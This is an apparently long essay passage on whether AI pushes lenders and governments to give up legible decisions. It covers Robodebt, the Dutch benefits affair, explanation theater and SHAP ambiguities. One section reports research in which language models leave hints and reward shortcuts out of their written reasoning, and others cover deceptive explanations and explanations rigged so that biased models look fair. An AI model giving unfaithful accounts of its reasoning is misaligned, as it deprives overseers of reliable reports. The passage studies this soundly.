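Managers can abandon legibility long before slow growth would drive their firms out of the market. If 10% of the remaining legible lenders became opaque each year, the legible share would fall from 90% to 10% in about 21 years, even if opaque lenders had no advantage.

Alchian expected a lot of copying, because managers who can't tell what will work imitate whatever successful firms seem to have in common. He added that imitation spares them from making real decisions, which would be inexcusable if they went wrong. A manager whose opaque system failed along with everyone else's would have an excuse, unlike one who kept paying loan officers while profits fell behind. Copying would also make lenders more likely to fail together, since they would tend to buy the same systems.

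Managers may copy a practice that did not cause a competitor's success. If luck typically moves the gap between two lenders' yearly returns by ten percentage points, it would take almost 180 years of results to distinguish a 1.5-point advantage from chance. If a lender without loan officers grew quickly because its home city was booming, the whole industry could dismiss its own officers in imitation.

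The manufacturers in the consulting trial show that firms can also fail to copy profitable practices. But those practices took months of outside help to introduce, whereas a lender can stop reviewing loans in a day. Resuming reviews takes much longer if new officers need two years of training. So even if managers decided to stop and resume equally often, more of the industry would be opaque at any given time than they intended.

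### How large is the advantage now?

Software development is a good place to look for a large advantage, because programmers adopted AI early and use it heavily. An economist at MIT Sloan reports hearing that developers can now do in minutes work that used to take a day. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much of that speed reaches the finished product. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier.

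Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, recorded 180% more changes to their code. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that users can install. Demirer and colleagues think people are the bottleneck, because someone still has to review the code and prepare the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means more code does little to make up for a shortage of reviewers.

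This could support the view that legible firms will lose, because if people hold the work back, a firm that removed them might get the whole gain. Demirer and colleagues did not test that, since even the autonomous agents' changes needed human review before they became part of a project. The autonomous agents also did not clearly increase releases. Autocomplete raised releases by about 10% and agents working alongside a developer raised them by about 20%, which together account for the total increase of 30%.

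Customer demand may also be a bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues studied four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. A company that dismissed its reviewers to publish more apps would gain little if nobody used the extra ones.

These results leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, where the gains could be larger. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and they caution that other industries may differ. The tools are also still improving.

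Even a large gain in output doesn't necessarily produce a lasting difference in growth. If opaque firms became 30% bigger once and then grew no faster than anyone else, legible firms' market share would fall from 90% to 87% and stay there. For opaque firms to go from 10% to 90% of the market within 20 years through growth alone, they would need an advantage of 22% every year. For the invented lender's owners, that would be $22 million a year on their $100 million, almost fifteen times what the lender spends on legibility.

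## Do states face the same pressure as firms?

A lender that falls behind loses borrowers to other lenders, but a welfare office can't lose people that way, because those who think its decisions are wrong can't claim from another office. If competition makes governments give up legibility, it must do so in some other way.

Kulveit and colleagues describe three incentives for governments to hand work to AI systems. One is rivalry, since a country that relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation may fall behind a country that gives more power to AI. Another is efficiency, since AI systems can work around the clock and apply a policy consistently, and may eventually cost less than officials. The third is control, since AI systems that a government controls won't take bribes, build up their own power or refuse an order on grounds of conscience.

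Of the pressures on states, only rivalry depends on other countries. A government without foreign enemies would still want to save money, and a dictator would still want officials who never refuse an order.

Kulveit and colleagues expect automated government to become hard to question. A judge or a journalist can ask an official to explain a decision, but an AI system's reasoning might be too complicated for anyone to review without help from other AI systems. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them, and what the existing law is. Elections and oversight boards could continue while the people involved understood less and less of what they were overseeing.

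States also look after their people partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, and Kulveit and colleagues think governments living on taxes from AI companies could become similarly unresponsive. Such a government might stop explaining itself even without pressure from a rival. Norway is an exception to the oil pattern. It was already a settled democracy when it found oil in the 1960s and has remained one, so accountable institutions may survive if they are in place before the money arrives.

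### How often does a state disappear?

Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, a state died every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. There were about a third as many states then as now. If that means roughly 65 at a time, about 0.5% died each year, so a typical state could expect to last almost two centuries. About half the states that have died violently since 1816 later came back, which bankrupt firms rarely do.

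Since 1945, states have seldom conquered other states outright. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq tried to annex Kuwait in 1990 before a coalition drove it out. Fazal thinks the main reason is a norm against conquest, which Russia's invasion of Ukraine has severely tested. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, doubts that the norm explains much, because he finds that attempts to seize parts of states remained common. In his account, states have become more wary of war without becoming more respectful of borders, so aggressors now tend to pick small places with few people and no garrison, and hope that the other side won't go to war over them.

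On either explanation, very few states now disappear because they are badly run. Even when conquest was common, location was a greater danger than bad government. Fazal shows in *State Death* that the states most at risk were those that lay between two rivals. Poland disappeared as a state for more than a century after Austria, Prussia and Russia divided it among themselves. A better-organized government might have helped Poland resist, but the country would still have lain between rivals.

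Safety from conquest also protects bad governments. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili's argument that secure borders free the rulers of weak states from preparing to defend them. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself because he didn't need a strong army to keep his neighbours out. The same safety protects wasteful but open governments and opaque ones that make terrible mistakes.

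The pressure on states therefore comes mostly from relative power, imitation and fear. A government may automate because a rival's economy is growing faster, because other governments are automating, or because it fears being last. These motives can be powerful even if no state ever collapses, but unlike a firm's bankruptcy, they depend on what leaders believe, and a president can badly overestimate what a rival gains from AI. If legibility slowed a country's growth by 0.2 percentage points a year, its economy would be about 4% smaller after 20 years than it would otherwise have been. A worried minister might call that a defeat, but the state would survive and its government could still change course.

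### Does openness make states stronger?

Schultz and Weingast (2003) argue in *The Democratic Advantage* that liberal institutions help states in long rivalries by making it easier for them to borrow. Lenders are more willing to trust a government if they can punish leaders who default. Other things being equal, states with such institutions can borrow more at lower interest rates. Openness is part of the reason, since a democratic government finds it harder to hide how much it owes, but the power to punish leaders is at least as important.

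A slightly lower interest rate would pay for a lot of legibility. A government that owes $1 trillion would save $1 billion a year if its rate were 0.1 percentage points lower. That would cover reviews of 200 million decisions at $5 each, which is what the hypothetical lender pays for a five-minute review.

It is less clear that the saving exists. *Sovereign Debt and Regime Type* (Beaulieu, Cox and Saiegh, 2012) describes two studies of developing countries that found no advantage for democracies. One covered 80 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that democracies paid about the same interest as autocracies and were more likely to reschedule their debts. The other covered 50 countries from 1987 to 2003 and found that democracies received no better credit ratings than similar autocracies.

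Beaulieu and colleagues reply that these studies left out the autocracies that could not borrow on the bond market. Between 1987 and 2003, the main agencies rated democracies in 67% of country-years (one country in one year) and autocracies in only 17%. The rated autocracies were an unusual group, mostly oil-rich kingdoms and stable regimes in important markets, such as China and Singapore. After correcting for this, Beaulieu and colleagues find that democracies have better access to credit and also receive better ratings. The finding about ratings also depends on assuming that good institutions are part of the reason democracies are richer. Attributing that wealth to something else would make the ratings advantage smaller.

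Investors may care less about democracy than about transparent debt management. Cormier (2022), in *Democracy, Public Debt Transparency, and Sovereign Creditworthiness*, examined whether governments in developing countries publish data on their debts, publish plans for managing them, and borrow under clear rules. Those that did had better credit ratings. Democracy, the rule of law and property rights made little difference once he controlled for these practices. Autocracies can adopt the practices too. Because bondholders don't need to know why a ministry stopped a family's childcare benefit, a government can be legible to them and to hardly anyone else.

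Even this reward varies over time. Ballard-Rosa, Mosley and Wellhausen (2024) argue in *Contingent Advantage?* that how closely investors examine a country's politics depends on conditions in global capital markets. Investors look more closely when money is scarce, so a secretive government may borrow easily in a boom.

There is a similar debate about war. In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies had won 93% of the wars they started since 1816 and 63% of those in which they were attacked. For dictatorships, the figures were 60% and 34%. Reiter and Stam thought elected leaders avoid wars they might lose, because voters would punish them, and that open debate gives them a better idea of their chances. They also thought soldiers from democracies show more initiative. If open debate does help leaders choose their wars, having to explain a decision improves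 it.

Michael Desch replied that democracies won mainly because they were richer and had stronger allies. Reiter and Stam had also left out wars that ended in a draw, and had grouped countries that joined a war later with those that started it or were attacked at the beginning. When Alexander Downes reanalysed the data in 2009 and changed both choices, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win. The 93% figure also rests on only about fifteen cases, so a few different decisions about what counts as starting or winning a war can change the result.

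Downes's main example was Vietnam. Lyndon Johnson escalated the war in 1965 despite serious doubts that the United States could win, partly because he feared that losing South Vietnam would hurt him politically at home. This is a good objection to the claim that elections keep leaders out of hopeless wars, but a weaker one to openness, because Johnson played down the escalation to avoid a full public debate.

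### When there are only seconds to decide

The argument that legibility is a competitive disadvantage is strongest in combat. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away, travelling at one kilometre a second. If an officer takes 15 seconds to confirm that it is a missile, the crew has five seconds left to stop it. A navy that insisted on this check could lose the ship and its crew within seconds, whereas the lender can fund slow reviews out of its profits for years.

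The same 15 seconds would not matter if planners were choosing a target for the following week. Armies also spend much of their time on supplies, repairs and training, where a person can usually wait for an explanation. The need for speed is therefore a reason to delegate particular decisions, but not to run a whole army without understanding it. The pressure could still spread. If one side's AI systems cut the time needed to plan an operation from two days to ten minutes, the other side's planners would be slow by comparison.

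Acting quickly on a system's judgment can also kill the wrong people. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as a hostile missile. British investigators noted that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. Less than two weeks later, a Patriot shot down an American navy jet and killed its pilot. The soldiers who shot down the Tornado could have held their fire, but that power did not make the decision legible, because they had little time and little information that would have made them doubt the classification.

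Governments say they want to keep human judgment in the use of force, but some officials also warn against moving too slowly. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which need not mean that a person approves every shot. In May 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called again for a treaty to ban weapons that kill without human control. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI.

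In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in Spain endorsed principles that included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China did not. Reuters reported that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, because governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves while their adversaries go ahead.

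Brekelmans described the same trap for governments that Critch described for companies. Brekelmans's remark is good evidence that governments feel the pressure, but much weaker evidence that armies which keep human judgment lose wars. A government that fears falling behind will speed up whether or not the fear is justified.

### Two scandals that no rival punished

Outside war, a government can make serious mistakes for years without losing anything to another country. In 2015, Australia's government began the Robodebt scheme to find people who had been overpaid welfare. Their entitlement depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only their earnings over a longer period, such as a year. The scheme spread those earnings evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as evidence of their actual fortnightly earnings.

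Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. She earned A$26,000 over 13 fortnights. Averaged over all 26, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden that amount in every fortnight she was unemployed.

Anyone can do this sum by hand, so Robodebt is a clear example of an office that was illegible without using an opaque model. The early letters told people there was a discrepancy and left them to disprove it, sometimes with payslips several years old. Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies, but the scheme removed most of that work. Many people could not tell where their debt had come from, and often nobody in the office had checked it.

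Some officials had reason to know that the method was unlawful. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that it did not fit the legislation. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department kept using the method and did not appeal. An appeal would have led to a more public ruling. Legal aid lawyers then took test cases to the Federal Court, and the government conceded in November 2019.

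When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 people, or almost A$2,000 each. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme, which was supposed to save billions, had cost about A$971 million and saved about A$406 million. In 2025, the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

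The Dutch childcare benefits affair lasted even longer. For more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. It could reclaim a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, and some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

An opaque model played a part here. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the authority used a self-learning system to choose which applications to check, and its inputs included whether the applicant was Dutch. The officials who received the selected files did not learn why the system had flagged those files. But officials could read the rule that made a small mistake so expensive, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019.

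A lawyer for some of the parents, the national ombudsman, journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, and a few persistent members of parliament gradually exposed the affair. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the cabinet resigned a month later. The government promised at least €30,000 to each wronged parent. It then thought 26,000 parents were affected, which would have meant paying at least €780 million. It later recognized many more, and the total cost has run into billions of euros.

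No foreign government gained noticeably from either scandal. Voters, the closest thing a government has to customers, were slow to react. The Australian government won an election in May 2019, while Robodebt was still running. In the Netherlands, Mark Rutte's party came first in an election two months after his cabinet resigned over the benefits affair. Voters had other things to consider, including a pandemic in the Dutch case.

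Robodebt lasted for years even though it lost money, so its survival does not show that illegibility was an advantage. An insurer that wrongly billed 433,000 customers would probably have lost many of them. Australia ended the scheme because people could demand records, appeal to a tribunal and take the government to court. These safeguards worked slowly, and officials resisted them for a long time, but foreign competition would not have stopped the scheme without them.

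### Why governments owe reasons anyway

Someone who receives a demand from the state has to pay or fight it, so courts require public bodies to give reasons even when this is inefficient. A judge can't decide whether an agency followed the law if the agency can't say what it did.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, uses "scrutability" to mean how well outsiders can follow the reasons for a government's decision and find out who is responsible for it. Scrutability alone does not make a government accountable, because the government can explain a decision perfectly and still refuse to change it.

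Good performance doesn't remove the need to give reasons, as Abiri illustrates with social media companies. These companies gave people far more ways to speak and organize, yet faced a crisis of trust because many users doubted their right to set the rules. When government agencies automate, they may leave people without a fair hearing, change a rule by updating a model instead of consulting the public, or keep too few records for a court to examine. An automated welfare office could do all of this and still make fewer mistakes than its staff did.

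Giving reasons has some practical benefit. Abiri cites research showing that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when officials explain them clearly. Since governments can't send an inspector to every home, they depend on most people paying taxes and obeying laws willingly. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI could make governments less dependent on such cooperation. The practical benefit would then shrink just as citizens lost their other means of influence, and the duty to give reasons would matter more.

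Abiri does not think officials must be able to trace every output of a model. When they can't, they could publish lasting principles for what the system will and won't do, send a short letter explaining any serious decision, and give people a reliable way to have it reconsidered. This would cost far less than having someone review every case.

The duty can still become burdensome. American agencies have to keep records, answer public comments and justify their rules in detail, and Caputo calls the accumulated burden a "scrutability tax". In his example, a recent change to the national limit on fine particles in the air took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page introduction to what the law calls a "concise general statement". Each requirement was meant to make government easier to check, but together they have made it harder to understand. Some of the burden therefore comes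 from pursuing legibility badly, and a government could reduce that part without hiding anything.

Caputo thinks the US Supreme Court is trying to make government easier to follow by moving power to people the public can identify. In June 2026, for example, it ended a 90-year-old precedent that let Congress stop the president from firing the heads of expert agencies at will. This makes it clearer whom to blame, but Caputo argues that it also weakens the expertise government needs. Meanwhile, federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI and class 445 of them as high-impact.

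He hopes AI will make it possible to keep both the expertise and the oversight. Courts and legislators could use it to search enormous records and find the assumptions behind a decision. He would require agencies to keep a file on each AI system, recording its purpose, tests and versions, and to treat a major update as a change in the rules. Judges would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly. One audit could support thousands of decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

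Such a file might have stopped Robodebt early. Testing the averaging rule on a few hundred people with irregular work would have shown that it produced false debts. But officials had legal advice against the scheme before it began, and they went ahead anyway. They might also have ignored a file that only they could read, so outsiders would need the right to see it and the power to make the agency respond.

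## How can an explanation satisfy a demand without showing how the decision was made?

A short letter explaining a serious decision, as Abiri proposes, takes an office very little work, but even a clear and polite letter can be wrong about how the office decided. Suppose the invented lender's opaque system refuses an applicant mainly because of where she lives, and the lender writes to her that her credit card debt is too high. She accepts the reason because she does have a lot of debt. The lender has met her demand for an explanation, but she now understands the decision less well than if it had written nothing.

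Explanation theater means meeting explainability demands with post-hoc rationalizations that do not show how decisions are made. It can be deliberate or sincere. One manager might know that the applicant's address mattered but cite credit card debt because it is less likely to lead to a complaint. Another might buy explanation software, get "credit card debt" from it, and pass that on in good faith. The applicant receives the same letter either way, but a fine may deter a manager who is hiding something and not one who believes the letter.

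### Plausible or faithful?

*Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a paper on AI fact-checking of health questions, calls an explanation plausible when it fits what the recipient expects in that context. Whether it is faithful depends on the model. According to Madsen and colleagues, a faithful explanation must correctly predict how the output changes when someone alters the thing it names, and the model must have been trained to handle that kind of alteration.

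The lender could test its letter by running the application again without the debt. If the score barely moves, the letter is probably unfaithful. The second requirement rules out careless versions of this test. If the lender set the applicant's income to zero but left her salaried job and her mortgage in the file, the system would be scoring a kind of applicant missing from its training data, so the result would reveal little about how it treats real applicants.

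An explanation that accurately describes how a decision was made can sound absurd. If a lender's system lowers applicants' scores for applying at three in the morning, the true reason will look like a mistake, and an applicant may find a false reason, such as her debt, more convincing. A lender that chose its explanation software by asking customers which letters they preferred would be selecting for plausible explanations, whether or not they were accurate.

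### One score, three answers

Even an honest lender has to choose how to divide responsibility for a decision among the factors behind it. Suppose a fraud check gives an application a score of 1 if the applicant's bank account and address are both new, and 0 otherwise. An applicant meets both conditions, and the lender wants to tell her how much each one contributed to her score.

It could remove one condition from her file and see what changes. The score falls from 1 to 0 whichever condition it removes, so each gets a credit of 1. Or it could start from a case in which neither condition holds and add one of them. The score stays at 0, so each gets a credit of 0.

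It could also add the conditions one after the other, try both orders, and average the results. The condition that comes first adds nothing and the one that comes second adds 1, so each gets one half. This average is the Shapley value, the rule from game theory behind SHAP. For two conditions A and B, the general formula in Popoola and Sheppard (2026), *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, reduces to

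credit for A = ½ × [v(A) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)] = ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½

where v is the score when only the conditions in brackets hold.

| Method | New account | New address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each condition | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Add each condition to an empty case | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over both orders | ½ | ½ | 1 |

All three calculations are correct. Only the Shapley credits add up to the score, which is a good reason to prefer them, but the applicant can't tell from them how many conditions she needs to change to clear the flag. Under the original rule, changing one is enough. Suppose instead that the score were 1 when *either* condition held. The Shapley credits would still be one half each, but she would have to change both conditions. Removing one condition at a time would also mislead her under the either-or rule, because the score would stay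 at 1 and neither condition would seem to matter.

The lender could avoid all this by telling her the rule, but it can't do the same for a model that combines hundreds of inputs, because the rule fits in one sentence and the model doesn't.

### How much do the methods disagree in practice?

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) applied four explanation methods to a model's prediction of one person's income from American census data. SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the person's age, while DiCE, which generates counterfactual explanations, ranked capital gains as the most important factor.

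Counterfactual explanations leave even more room for choice. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for every person in a German dataset with 20 facts about each borrower. A lender could truthfully give an applicant any one of them.

Models that predict about equally well can also lead to different explanations. On a diabetes dataset, two kinds of model agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP explanations of the same prediction for the same patient could differ quite a lot between them. In the German data, two credit models had accuracies of 76% and 74%. When both made the same decision about a borrower, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other. If a lender replaced its model, the advice it had given a borrower might therefore no longer work.

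Bordt and colleagues also trained a cancer classifier on random labels, so that it learned nothing useful. Its SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart from those of a version that was right 96% of the time. These examples come from small, standard datasets, and they don't show how often a real lender would have such problems.

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, found more agreement between models. They trained 85 models to predict California house prices and 85 to predict wine quality, then kept those whose error was within 15% of the best model's. Pairs of these models disagreed about the most important input 10% to 12% of the time under SHAP and at most 3% of the time under LIME.

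Agreement doesn't make an explanation faithful, though. Spieker and colleagues also ran an easy test, checking whether changing the input that an explanation ranked highest moved the prediction more than changing the one it ranked lowest. The explanations failed in 6% of cases for houses. For wine, SHAP failed in 26% of cases and LIME in 20%. The rankings were still much better than random ones, but an applicant who pays off a debt because the lender ranked it first may need a more reliable ranking.

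### When the explainer would rather not be challenged

Bordt and colleagues think these ambiguities do little harm when everyone wants the same thing. An engineer debugging a model has no reason to mislead herself, and a company making diagnostic software wants the doctors who use it to understand it. A bank that has refused a loan is in a different position because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal. Bordt and colleagues call such situations adversarial and argue that post-hoc explanations fail in them.

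They argue that people want explanations so they can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time, and that an explanation helps with these only if it is true. But a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so the bank can choose among many defensible explanations. It has an incentive to choose one that gives the applicant nothing to contest. An outside examiner can't show that the bank chose wrongly, because there is no correct explanation to compare with the bank's.

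The examiner could at least check that the explanation fits the model, but only if the bank let her run cases through the model. Bordt and colleagues say that with that access, she should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing how the model treats men and women. Popoola and Sheppard's survey adds that people can deliberately make post-hoc explanations misleading so that a discriminatory model appears fair.

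The argument works well against explanations that a bank offers in its own defence, but less well against explanations offered as advice. Testing the decisions would show how the bank treats groups of people, but it would not tell one applicant what to change, as a counterfactual could. If the bank tells her she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt, she can pay off $1,000 and apply again, and the bank will look bad if it refuses her a second time. The bank still decides which of the hundred true statements to make, so it can give her useful advice about her debt without telling her what she would need to know about her address to allege discrimination.

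Bordt and colleagues also point out that people have more reason to be truthful when they will deal with each other again. A bank may deal with an applicant only once, but it will deal with its regulator again next year.

They recommend interpretable models for cases where society is unwilling to trust the bank's discretion. They expect these models to be harder to manipulate, though they knew of no research that had tested this in adversarial settings.

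### Do language models give their real reasons?

A language model's written reasoning can serve as an explanation without a separate tool. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether this reasoning mentions what changed the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it. Young (2026) summarizes these results in *Lie to Me* and repeats the test on other models.

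In another Anthropic experiment, training increased how often models exploited hints to earn a reward, but the models mentioned those hints less than 2% of the time. A lender whose model had learned a similar shortcut could read pages of sensible reasoning about an applicant without discovering the shortcut.

Young tested 12 openly available models and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The models mentioned the hint in about 70% of these cases, from 40% for the worst model to 90% for the best. Larger models did not consistently mention it more often. DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 39% in the earlier test, now scored 75%. Young gives three likely reasons for the increase: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the new test counted more kinds of statement as a mention. Judging the same responses differently raised the overall figure from 70%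 to 83%. The percentages depend heavily on the test, so neither 25% nor 90% is a good estimate of how often a lender's model would give its real reasons.

How often models mentioned a hint also varied widely with the type of hint. They mentioned it 79% of the time when it claimed to come from an answer key that someone had accessed without permission, 54% when it was a professor's opinion, and 36% when it claimed that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. The hints they most often left out resemble ordinary influences on office decisions, such as a senior colleague's opinion or what someone decided last time.

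An applicant usually sees only the final answer. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 88% of their reasoning texts but only 29% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and none of its answers. Young interprets this as suppression, but the instructions asked for exactly one answer, so the models may have been keeping their answers short. Either way, the lender's staff could have a fairly good record of what influenced the model while the applicant gets a letter that doesn't mention that influence.

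Even a model's full written reasoning may come too late to have caused its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers examined models' internal activity and found that the models had settled on an answer early but kept writing out reasoning. The researchers called this "Reasoning Theater".

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two other ways written reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may need to write at length because the extra text gives it more room to calculate, even though the words don't describe the calculation. Or the exact wording may carry information that a reader can't see. Each problem needs its own test. For example, researchers can test whether the wording matters by paraphrasing the reasoning and checking whether the model then does worse.

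No leading developer publishes a full set of such tests, according to Davies and Bearman. OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's and, in some situations, less faithful. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its tests, but less of it in its more powerful models. Both companies mostly test their own systems, and outsiders can't easily repeat the tests.

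Some researchers think the hint experiments make models' reasoning look less faithful than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint slightly biases the reasoning and that this bias builds up over many steps. Similarly, a loan officer who hears that the branch manager likes an applicant might read each ambiguous payslip a little more generously. Every reason she writes down would have affected her decision, even though she never mentions the manager.

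Such a record could help a colleague predict how the officer would treat a similar applicant. Mayne and colleagues, whose study of 18 advanced models Davies and Bearman cite, similarly argue that language models' explanations of themselves help people predict what the models will do. But the officer's record would not help someone investigating favouritism at the branch.

### "Because I have to make copies"

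An institution can satisfy a demand with a poor explanation only if the recipient accepts it. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) tested how little content a reason needs. An experimenter approached people who were about to use a photocopier at a New York university and asked to go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") and some an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and as big if the experimenter had more.

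| Reason | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a big favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour, but no better than giving no reason for a big one. The figures for the big favour don't support a popular version of the study, quoted in the blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), which treats "because" as a magic word that makes people listen.

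The groups were also small. Nine of the 15 people who heard no reason agreed to the small favour, compared with 14 of the 15 who heard the empty reason, so the famous result depends on a difference of five people. In a partial replication published in 1985, Valerie Folkes found that people did pay attention to the reason even for small favours, and were more willing to help when the problem was outside the asker's control.

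A refused loan matters a great deal to the applicant, so she will probably notice if the lender's only reason is that she "did not meet our lending criteria". The experiment may better describe the employee who has to confirm that every letter contains an explanation. After reading many letters, he may check only that something follows the word "because". Bordt and colleagues quote the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale, who warn that a right to an explanation could create a "transparency fallacy", in which an institution appears to comply but the recipient gains nothing.

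*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarizes several tests of empty explanations in software, which had mixed results. In a system that recommended healthy choices, empty explanations affected users' trust as much as real ones did. In another study, people agreed with an AI classifier more often when it gave an empty explanation than when it gave none. But in two studies, empty explanations increased trust, or made a decision seem less biased, only when people thought a human rather than a machine had given them.

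*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that explanations never raised users' stated trust in a classifier. When the classifier was right 76% of the time, explanations that poorly matched its workings lowered trust. Users also distrusted a classifier that was almost always wrong, whatever explanation came with it. But they could judge it by its obvious mistakes, which a refused applicant usually can't do.

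False explanations with real content may be more dangerous than empty ones. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) also found that such systems can strengthen people's belief in misinformation. Asking recipients whether they are satisfied is therefore a poor way to judge an explanation. *Beyond Satisfaction* describes a better test from earlier work by the same team, which measured how well people did on chess puzzles. People given explanations they could act on did significantly better than those given empty ones. A lender could check whether refused applicants who follow its advice are more likely to qualify next time.

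### People invent reasons too

Defenders of AI systems can reply that human explanations are often no better. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right much more often than the pair on the far left. None of the shoppers mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice with a plausible theory of what would cause such a choice, because they can't observe what caused it.

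A loan officer who refuses someone and writes "unstable employment" may sincerely be giving a reason that doesn't show how she made the decision. If so, human offices also give unfaithful explanations, and a lender that replaces her notes with SHAP explanations may not lose any faithfulness. Anyone who wants to show that AI makes explanations worse has to compare AI explanations with what officers actually write, not with an ideal account of the decision.

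Human offices can make even an invented reason useful. If the officer refuses one applicant for having changed jobs twice in a year, a colleague can ask why she approved another who had changed jobs three times. She then has to apply her stated reason to everyone or give it up. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, whom Bordt and colleagues cite, thinks European data protection law requires a justification for a decision, not an account of the calculation that produced it. On this view, the officer's reason only has to be lawful, relevant and consistent with her other decisions.

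A justification isn't always enough. Suppose two applicants have equally unstable employment and a loan officer refuses only the one with a foreign name. She can justify the refusal under the lender's policy, but the refused applicant still suffered discrimination. To detect it, someone has to know why she treated the two applicants differently.

Hidden bias is easier to test for in a model than in a loan officer, because the lender can run the same application twice and change only the name. An officer can't forget a file and judge it again. But a model applies any hidden bias to all 100,000 applications, while officers have different biases, so someone whom one officer refuses for a bad reason may do better with another.

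The lender could compare the two by taking 300 refusals by the model and 300 by its officers, changing only the fact that each refusal letter gave as the reason, and submitting the files again. The model would take seconds. For the human refusals, other officers would judge the original and changed versions of each file, with no officer seeing both. At five minutes a reading, this would take 50 hours and cost about $3,000. If changing the stated reason reversed more of the model's refusals than the officers', the model's letters would be more faithful, even if the officers' letters sounded more convincing.

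## Do sham explanations drive out real ones?

A false reason costs no more to print than a true one, so the lender has a third option besides staying legible and openly letting an opaque system decide. It could let the opaque system decide and buy software that produces convincing reasons. It would then keep the speed and accuracy of full delegation and might gain much of the trust that a legible lender earns, but it would miss errors that it could have caught by understanding the decisions.

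Suppose the software and the letters cost $0.1 million a year and real legibility costs $1.5 million. Suppose also that borrowers and investors together would pay an extra $1.5 million a year to a lender they believed to be legible, and that officers who understand the model catch errors worth $0.5 million a year. The three strategies compare as follows, in millions of dollars a year.

| Strategy | Cost | Gain from trust | Errors caught | Total |
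|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open opacity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation theater | −0.1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Real legibility | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

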